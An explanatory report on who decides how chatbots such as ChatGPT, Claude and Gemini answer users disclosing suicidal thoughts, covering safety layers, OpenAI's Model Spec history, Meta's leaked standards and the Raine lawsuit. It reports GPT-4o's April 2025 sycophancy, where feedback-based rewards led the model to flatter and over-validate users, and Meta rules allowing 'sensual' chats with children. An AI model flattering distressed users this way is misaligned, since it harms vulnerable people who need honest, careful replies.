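# Who decides how chatbots respond to people in crisis, and what companies disclose about it

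## What happens when someone tells a chatbot they are in crisis

People use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for tasks like homework and coding, and some also write to them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, mania or acute distress. A message that states or hints at any of these is a crisis disclosure. No employee reads it before the chatbot answers. People, mostly at the company that built the chatbot, have already made the decisions that determine the tone of the answer, whether a helpline number appears next to it, and how likely it is that another person ever learns of the message. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe companies making these decisions largely alone, with no agreed standard for a good reply.

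### The path of one message

In an invented case, a man has spent the evening using a chatbot to tidy up his job applications. Near midnight he writes, "I'm so tired. Honestly, everyone here would have it easier without me." He doesn't mention a suicide plan or ask for anything.

A company first has to decide whether to look for messages from people in crisis at all. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet checking conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

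The software places the man's sentence after the earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The developer writes those instructions for its own app, and a business writes them for a product it builds on the developer's model. Somebody also decides how much of the user's history the model can see, which in ChatGPT can include information from other conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which a specially trained model writes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary and how long it should count. If the man wrote something darker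 last week, tonight's reply may therefore be more careful, provided that last week is still within that period.

The company can also switch models partway through a conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

The model then writes its reply, which depends largely on its training. Its trainers have already decided what counts as a good answer, including how warm it should be, whether it should ask directly about suicide, and whether it should include a crisis referral, which points the person to outside help such as a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust. OpenAI records these judgements in taxonomies, detailed internal guides that sort sensitive conversations into types and describe desired and undesired replies to each. In August 2025, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to direct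 people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere.

There is good evidence that the referral comes from the trained models and not only from the apps around them. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, without a system prompt or any of the software a consumer app adds. The first reply contained a referral in 2,542 of them. But even the mildest opening lines voiced a wish to be dead, which the man with the job applications has not done.

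A classifier, an automated system separate from the chatbot's own answer, may also score messages or conversations for signs of risk. In Claude, a detection brings up a banner with crisis resources. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly". The man could therefore get a kind reply with no helpline number and a banner that has one, or the reverse, or neither. People decide the referral threshold (the level of apparent risk at which a pointer to help appears), whether users can dismiss the banner, and whose numbers it shows. Anthropic says it would rather show the banner to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. Users can dismiss it, and it does not reappear for about two hours. The numbers come from ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a network of verified helplines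 and services across more than 170 countries.

Finally, the company may escalate the conversation by passing it, or news of it, to a company reviewer, a parent, a chosen contact or the police. The level of apparent risk at which it does so is the escalation threshold, and nothing in the man's message would obviously cross it. OpenAI's human-review process of August 2025 was for users planning to harm others. Parents can receive safety notifications about a teenager's use, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Companies also choose how to staff this work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the volume.

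### Model, product and policy

Saltz and Leibowicz sort choices like these into three layers. At the model layer, developers decide what to train the model to do, and they can intervene by, for example, changing the training data. The product layer covers everything the user sees and interacts with, including the design of a helpline notice. The policy layer covers the rules and processes for human moderation and automated review, such as escalation steps. In the invented case, the wording of the reply belongs to the model layer, the banner and its two-hour pause to the product layer, and whether a reviewer opens the conversation to the policy layer.

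Separating the layers is useful partly because they can conflict. A product team may work under company goals such as keeping a conversation going or being liked by the user, while the safest thing for a man writing at midnight might be to end the chat and wake his sister. Each layer is also tested differently. Developers attack their own models with hostile prompts (red-teaming), designers watch how people use a notice, and trust-and-safety staff check how well reviewers apply the rules. Good results on one layer are weak evidence about the others. Nepal and colleagues note that this limits their own audit, since consumer apps may add instructions and safety layers that change what users get.

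When another company builds on the model, its product keeps the model's trained habits but may not have the banner or the reviewers. Meta, for example, publishes a classifier called Llama Guard that has a category for suicide and self-harm, but the businesses that build on Meta's models decide whether to use it. Saltz and Leibowicz did not cover such third-party products or outside oversight, so their frame fits ChatGPT better than a small companion app running on another company's model.

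Some choices involve more than one layer. ChatGPT's safety summaries need a trained model to write them, a product to store them and a policy on how long to keep them. A system prompt steers the model's behaviour much as training does, but whoever runs the app can rewrite it without retraining the model.

### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The last figure is OpenAI's attempt to measure emotional reliance, which means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

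The percentages are small but represent many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied them to the more than 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. According to the research site Sacra, OpenAI's Adam Fry had put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion by 2 November 2026. The last column below applies the 2025 percentages to that larger number, so its figures are not OpenAI estimates.

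| Sign | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users, if the share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

It is unclear whether the share held steady. OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and its users changed. ChatGPT grew by half, so the share would have had to fall to 0.10% for the number of people in the first row to stay level. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) still cited the old figure of 0.15% in November 2026. After releasing that figure, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use, as *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026)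 reported in October.

The rows can't be added to get a total, because one user can show several signs. They also don't cover every crisis disclosure. The 0.15% figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, and the man's remark about everyone having it easier is neither explicit nor a plan. OpenAI's count of messages is broader, with 0.05% containing explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

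Such cases are hard to measure because they are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 1,500 users in a million fit the description, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so a company that simply counted flags would report 0.23% of users instead of 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges false positives in its post but gives no rate for them.

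### What clinicians mean by risk

Psychologists would recognise what the man wrote from the interpersonal theory of suicide, in which believing that one is a burden to others, combined with feeling that one does not belong, can lead to a desire to die. One sentence is not enough to tell how much danger he is in.

Clinicians place suicidal thinking on a spectrum. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead without any intention of bringing it about. Active ideation is thinking about killing oneself. Intent is some intention of acting on those thoughts, with or without a specific plan. Clinicians use the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) to describe these degrees in common terms. In the version Nepal and colleagues adapted for their test, a passive wish to be dead is level 1, non-specific active thoughts are level 2, and intent is level 4 or 5. People move up and down the spectrum,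 sometimes within a single conversation, so a rating made at the start of a chat can be wrong by the end. Self-injury without any wish to die is a distinct behaviour, but it raises the risk of later suicide.

Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) is a programme that teaches laypeople, called gatekeepers, to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to get help, and put them in touch with someone who can provide it. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots might be thought of as gatekeepers instead of as emergency services. The idea is attractive because gatekeepers need no clinical licence, but the referral is difficult for a chatbot. A clinician can make a warm handoff, bringing the patient into direct contact with the next source of care. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral.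 A chatbot typically offers a phone number. Anthropic tells users that it sends none of their conversations to helplines, which protects their privacy but also means that a user who calls has to explain their situation again.

In safety planning, a clinician and patient together write a short document that lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to put dangerous means out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is no substitute for a safety plan. Anthropic's crisis banner can link to a tool from the nonprofit Koko that guides a user through a plan in about five minutes, though without a clinician.

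Nobody can predict suicide with any certainty. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, which a chatbot usually has no record of. Any risk threshold a company picks will therefore flag many people who would never have acted and miss some who do. Clinicians face the same problem, and some doubt that anyone should sort people into risk levels at all.

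### A clinician's duties and a developer's position

A therapist who heard the man's sentence would already be bound by a duty of care, structured protocols for assessing risk, and enforceable legal rules on when to act, including when to break confidentiality because a patient is in imminent danger. In the United States, the federal law HIPAA would protect the record of what he said.

Releasing a chatbot does not by itself give a developer a therapist's obligations. Saltz and Leibowicz find no protection equivalent to HIPAA for what users disclose to the systems they surveyed. In early 2026, they knew of no company that referred suicide or self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with a human helper. Varadarajan and colleagues cite the concern that AI cannot assume a therapist's obligations and accountability, especially with suicidal users. Companies make a similar point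 in their own defence, as when Anthropic states that Claude is no substitute for professional mental health care. The same document describes internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when staff receive a report from a user or a third party. This resembles a clinician's risk assessment, but the company sets its own procedures.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. But Nepal and colleagues note that current laws and frameworks do not specify what a chatbot should do when the user turns down the referral, so the developer still decides.

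Clinicians' duties may not suit chatbots without changes, because some people keep quiet in front of professionals for fear of a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and the most common reason given for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. The more severe their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. A rule that sent every serious disclosure to a third party could therefore discourage some people from disclosing. However, the survey did not test whether following these preferences would keep people safer.

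## Who makes the decisions inside a company

Several teams inside a company decide together how a chatbot responds when a user discloses a crisis, and the teams' names are easy to confuse. At OpenAI, teams called Model Policy, Model Behavior, product policy and safety systems have influenced what the chatbot tells suicidal users. Generally, policy staff write the rules, training teams build them into the model, product teams design the app, and investigators search for misuse. Executives decide what to launch, sometimes against the advice of the company's specialists.

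### Policy, training and product teams

Anthropic gives much of the policy work to its Safeguards team, which includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team writes the Usage Policy (the rules on what people may use Claude for), tests new models on topics such as self-harm, and runs the classifiers that look for violations. Separate fine-tuning teams train the model, and Safeguards staff discuss with them which traits Claude should have. When a test produces a harmful reply, the two groups can change how training scores replies or adjust the system prompt. Advice from ThroughLine, which supplies the helpline numbers for Claude's banner, also reaches the trainers through these discussions. Anthropic describes this work as collaborative and does not explain who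 makes the final decision if the policy staff want a more cautious reply than the trainers do.

Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of user well-being policy, leads a team that covers child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content. Linthicum's ASU+GSV Summit speaker page lists a master's degree in clinical psychology and an earlier job leading TikTok's global policy team for mental health issues. This mix of clinical training and policy experience suits the job, which involves writing rules for an enormous number of conversations rather than treating patients.

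Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy team. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that in 2025 she led the company's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. OpenAI's Model Behavior team is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Johannes Heidecke's safety systems group produced the October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or emotional attachment. The product policy team writes rules and safeguards for how people can use OpenAI's products.

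Fidji Simo joined OpenAI in August 2025 as CEO of Applications. Mental health was one of her first initiatives, and she oversaw the introduction of parental controls. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025) reports that she managed everything except research and computing infrastructure, which chief executive Sam Altman oversaw himself. Under that division, Altman was responsible for the training behind a chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager, and Simo was responsible for the alert sent to the teenager's parents.

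Saltz and Leibowicz found in early 2026 that when Google's filter rates a prompt as very likely to involve suicide or self-harm, Gemini directs the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. Whoever sets the filter therefore has more control over how Gemini answers an explicit message than the people who train its tone.

### What a business that builds on the model can change

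Many people use these models through another business's app, and that business's staff make some of the choices. They start from the model's defaults, meaning how it behaves when neither the business nor the user has asked for anything different. Crisis referrals are one default, since the models that Nepal and colleagues audited gave them without any system prompt. The business can write a system prompt that gives the chatbot a name and a personality, restricts its subjects, or tells it which helpline to recommend. It can also add its own notices, age checks and human reviewers.

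If the developer hosts the model, so that customers send it messages but never get a copy, the developer keeps control of the training and the usage rules and can intervene during a conversation. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a violation, the company can add instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from replying. It can also warn customers or close their accounts. But these measures are meant for misuse such as spam and malware, and they offer much less protection against an app that breaks no rule but responds badly to people in despair.

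Meta has less control over what businesses do with its Llama models because businesses can download and retrain them. Its acceptable use policy prohibits using Llama for suicide or self-harm purposes, but its Llama Guard classifier is optional.

A developer that hosts its model can also refuse a customer altogether. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI employees argued about whether the companion app Replika should be using the company's language model. A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times, describes Replika users who said they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some of her colleagues thought letting Replika use the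 model was risky. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content.

That rule addressed sexual content more than dependence. A companion app without erotic content could still attract the same lonely users, and OpenAI's own chatbot would soon raise the same problem.

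### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders began getting puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to some of his senior staff to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said this was how the behaviour got "on our radar". The emails were one of the company's first warnings because its investigators were not looking for the behaviour.

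OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They compared these in an A/B test with a small number of users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team ran its own informal "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model at length. A team member told the New York Times that HH had felt off to them. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

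OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account. The company acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But it said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. If the employees are right, the people responsible for ChatGPT's tone had identified sycophancy as a problem before the launch, and the executives had received more than a vague warning.

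Both accounts agree that OpenAI had good test scores and user feedback, but also reservations from its testers, and that it launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". OpenAI later said this was the wrong call, but did not name the person who made it, writing only that "we" decided. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and Altman announced it on X as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality", but neither fact establishes who gave the final approval.

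The testers were outnumbered partly because OpenAI had no launch test for the behavior that worried them. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. A model can pass a test of how it answers direct questions about suicide and still agree for hours with a user's bleak or grandiose ideas. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

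The fault came from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made several other changes that each looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

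OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's choice of a replacement for HH has had less attention than HH's launch. The company went back to GG, the version from late March, and described it as more balanced. Yet Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of the nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations that the New York Times uncovered. The decision to restore GG, despite knowing its tendency toward sycophancy, is more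 important than the launch of HH for understanding how OpenAI weighed this risk.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its process for approving models, treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch even when user metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

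### Meta's chatbot standards

OpenAI went ahead with a launch after its specialists raised a concern, whereas Meta's specialists approved the rules that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" chats with children. In August 2025, Reuters reported on those rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, quotes the document as saying that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

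The standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed Meta AI to write false content if it added a disclaimer, and to write some statements demeaning people for their race. According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". It therefore sets outer limits, which can show a trainer what to tolerate but not what a good answer looks like. Of the passages that Reuters published, the closest to a rule for responding to someone in crisis is a ban on giving definitive healthcare advice in phrases such as "I recommend".

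Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to release the updated document.

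The explanation that these were errors is hard to reconcile with the approvals. Reviewers could miss one bad example in 200 pages, but a letter published by Senator Markey's office points out that the document repeatedly set out hypothetical conversations with children. Several departments had reviewed it, and Meta withdrew the passages only when journalists asked about them. Perhaps each department checked the text for its own concerns and assumed that another was checking for risks to children, but Reuters' account does not establish whether this happened.

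Another possible reason is that Meta's habits came from moderating users' posts. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that a platform that allows a troubling post is in a different position from one that produces the material itself. A rule about how much to tolerate may be defensible for users' posts, but it works badly for a chatbot's reply to a frightened teenager, because the company itself produces that reply.

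### Engagement targets and safety advice

Critics claim that usage targets outweigh safety advice when the two conflict. The GPT-4o launch supports this claim, and OpenAI's interest in usage targets began earlier. Turley told the New York Times that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues did not see why this mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

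Users' preferences also directly shaped GPT-4o. OpenAI trained it on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily in this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them better, which is a reason to be careful about treating popularity as a measure of quality.

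The pressure continued after the April rollback. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to the New York Times. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

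OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without lengthening conversations, by attracting people who ask one question a day. Still, it had reason to be careful about heavy use. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since people who were already lonely or unwell may have used ChatGPT more.

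The Wall Street Journal also reported that Altman wanted OpenAI to make "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interpreted this as putting engagement first, even if that meant more sycophancy. That is possible, but user signals also include complaints, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company could use the same data to find replies that hurt people.

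OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. That is a fair inference about someone who uses it to write code, but a daily-return figure also counts people who cannot stay away. OpenAI would need another measure to tell healthy engagement from unhealthy engagement, and its estimates of emotional attachment are a start.

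Staff disputes are weaker evidence. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after she opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that she discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She denies the discrimination. The timing alone doesn't show why she was fired. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, drawing on the Financial Times, names Vallone among several people who left as OpenAI shifted resources towards ChatGPT. It links several of the departures to disagreements over resources but doesn't say that hers was one of them.

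Some of OpenAI's decisions went the other way. It withdrew HH within days and made GPT-5 less flattering than its predecessor. The claim therefore holds for the April launch, by OpenAI's own admission, but not as a general rule. The return to GG suggests that capability can also outweigh safety advice. There is even less evidence about Meta's chatbots, because the published passages show who approved the standards but not why.

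### Who signs off

OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", but did not say whose approval a launch would need. Meta's leaked document named departments and one job title. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the leak in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, understood why Meta had kept the text confidential but was frustrated because such documents are some of the best guides to how these systems should behave. Saltz and Leibowicz blame legal sensitivity and competition for how little the companies share even with each other.

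Frequent staff changes make responsibility harder to trace. By the end of July 2026, Vallone, Beiermeister and Simo had left the OpenAI posts described above, and Heidecke was leaving his. Vallone took her experience with replies to distressed users to the alignment team at Anthropic, a competitor. Her manager there, Jan Leike, had left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

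Simo stepped down for medical reasons and became a part-time adviser, according to The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Kwon would take over much of her role, and that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, would take on some of it. Brockman had already been running the product teams during her medical leave.

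Heidecke's departure followed a reorganisation that merged OpenAI's safety and research teams. Zeff, in WIRED, quoted a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Chen explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

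The merger could help with the problem that the GPT-4o update exposed. In April 2025, testers raised doubts only after the model was finished and already had good scores and satisfied users. Safety staff who work alongside researchers from the start could object to a risky reward signal before anyone trains on it. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argue that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. Chen promised safety staff "an earlier and more direct role in shaping" launch decisions, a role that may not include the power to stop a launch.

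## The written rules and how they have changed

A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how its model should act. OpenAI has published several versions of its own, the Model Spec, since 2024, so readers can compare what the company wanted ChatGPT to do for a suicidal user at different times. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the result. OpenAI does not name any of these people, nor does it name those who approve its launches.

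### OpenAI's rules from 2022 to 2026

In a July 2022 guideline, written before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI told the people who produced its training examples that the assistant should refuse requests for inappropriate content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". Self-harm was one of seven categories of such content, along with hate, malware and others, and OpenAI defined it as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. The passage appears in the *First Amended Complaint* that the law firm Edelson PC filed in October 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

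That definition concerns the text a user wants from the assistant. Someone who writes that they want to die has not asked for text promoting self-harm, and the passage has no separate instruction for answering them.

OpenAI published its first draft of the Model Spec on 8 May 2024. A surviving copy, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), separates rules that neither users nor businesses can override from defaults that they can. One rule was that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In OpenAI's example, when a user asks about methods, the assistant refuses and offers some words of support.

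Under OpenAI's defaults for conversations about mental health, the assistant was supposed to give people room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources where applicable. It was not supposed to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI's example was a user who admits to suicidal thoughts. The good reply acknowledges the person's feelings, suggests talking to someone they trust, and lists crisis lines. In one of the bad replies, the assistant says it is uncomfortable and proposes another subject. OpenAI therefore seems to have been thinking of a chatbot that avoids responding to the disclosure, although the wording was broad enough to cover ending a conversation for safety reasons.

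The 12 February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) arranged its rules by level of authority. The self-harm ban, under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations", was at platform level, so no user or business could override it. OpenAI also added requirements to this section: the assistant had to convey that the user was not alone, and always advise immediate help for someone in imminent danger. The mental health default was at user level, so an explicit instruction from a user or business could replace it. OpenAI strengthened this default from saying the assistant "should not" change or quit the conversation to saying it "should never" do so, and added guidance on acknowledging feelings, praising the user's resilience, and avoiding diagnoses and empty reassurance.

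Because the rules have different levels of authority, a business whose app runs on OpenAI's models could tell the model to drop its sympathetic manner, but not to help with self-harm or withhold urgent advice from someone in imminent danger.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added wording on indirect signals of risk to its *Model Spec* (2025), which the February version did not have. The new version says the model should give the same supportive reply when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user never mentions suicide. One of its examples, "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good", is close to what the man with the job applications wrote.

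OpenAI also widened the ban on encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The assistant should sympathise with the feeling without endorsing the belief. In the examples on delusions, the assistant refers users to help once they show distress. If someone calmly writes that newscasters can read their thoughts, the assistant should take an interest and ask about times when this did not seem to happen. If the person adds that it is stressing them, the assistant should suggest a clinician or a trusted person and give crisis numbers. OpenAI then marks the earlier, gentler reply as a minor fault. The example for mania is a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants a cheap flight to Iceland the next day. The assistant should encourage the user to rest and talk to someone instead of listing flights.

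In its post on sensitive conversations that month, OpenAI presented these additions as longstanding goals made more explicit.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: putting teenagers' safety first, promoting support from people offline, treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and being transparent. The model should take extra care with subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. When a teenager is at imminent risk, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The principles only help if OpenAI recognises that a user is a teenager, so the company was also introducing a model that estimates age and applies the teenage rules when it is unsure.

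The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a text reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped much of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to interpret a user's intentions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

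| Version | Key wording | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | "provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" | Requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | "should not change or quit the conversation" | Default for mental health; a separate rule bans encouraging or enabling self-harm |
| February 2025 | "should never change or quit the conversation" | Same default, longer; the ban stays, at platform level |
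| October 2025 | "even if suicidal or self-injurious intent is not stated explicitly" | Indirect signals; the ban now also covers delusions and mania |
| December 2025 | "Put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals" | Users aged 13 to 17 |
| October 2026 | "consider context carefully" | How conversations and memories inform the model's reading of users |

### The Raine family's argument

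Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI weakened its protection for suicidal users twice before their son died, both times to keep people talking. They argue that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation. In February 2025, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and only asked the model to take extra care and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

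They also allege that the effect was visible in their son's use. A *News Alert* (2025) written from the family's side reports that he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, with self-harm language in 1.6% of them, and 300 a day by April, with self-harm language in 17%. According to the alert, the two rule changes turn the case from one about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct.

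The complaint's claim about May 2024 is partly right. OpenAI's only published instruction on self-harm had been to refuse, and the new default told the model to keep talking. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should leave the subject alone can fairly call that a loss of protection. But the complaint overstates the 2022 passage, which covers requests for harmful content, not "any discussion" of suicide. The May 2024 text still tells the model to refuse those requests, including requests for methods.

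The date is also doubtful. In August 2025, on the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. If that is accurate, ChatGPT had stopped answering disclosures with a bare refusal more than a year before the first Model Spec. OpenAI made this statement under pressure, and only its training records could confirm it.

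The claim about February 2025 is weaker. OpenAI kept the sentence banning the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm word for word, at the highest level of authority, and added further duties. The phrase about trying to prevent imminent harm comes from a neighbouring rule, which OpenAI illustrates with a gas leak, unstable scaffolding and a chainsaw. The May 2024 version had no list called "disallowed content" from which to remove self-harm. OpenAI created that category in February 2025 and put self-harm in a different part of the same chapter, "Stay in bounds", which it said was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. The complaint acknowledges that the ban remained but calls it ineffective. The *News Alert* less accurately describes the ban as downgraded.

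Another change that February did loosen the structure of the rules, though the family does not rely on it. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, pointed out that the old rules were outside the chain of command and the new ones were inside it, so anyone with platform-level authority could change them. This gave OpenAI, but not its users, more freedom to change the rules.

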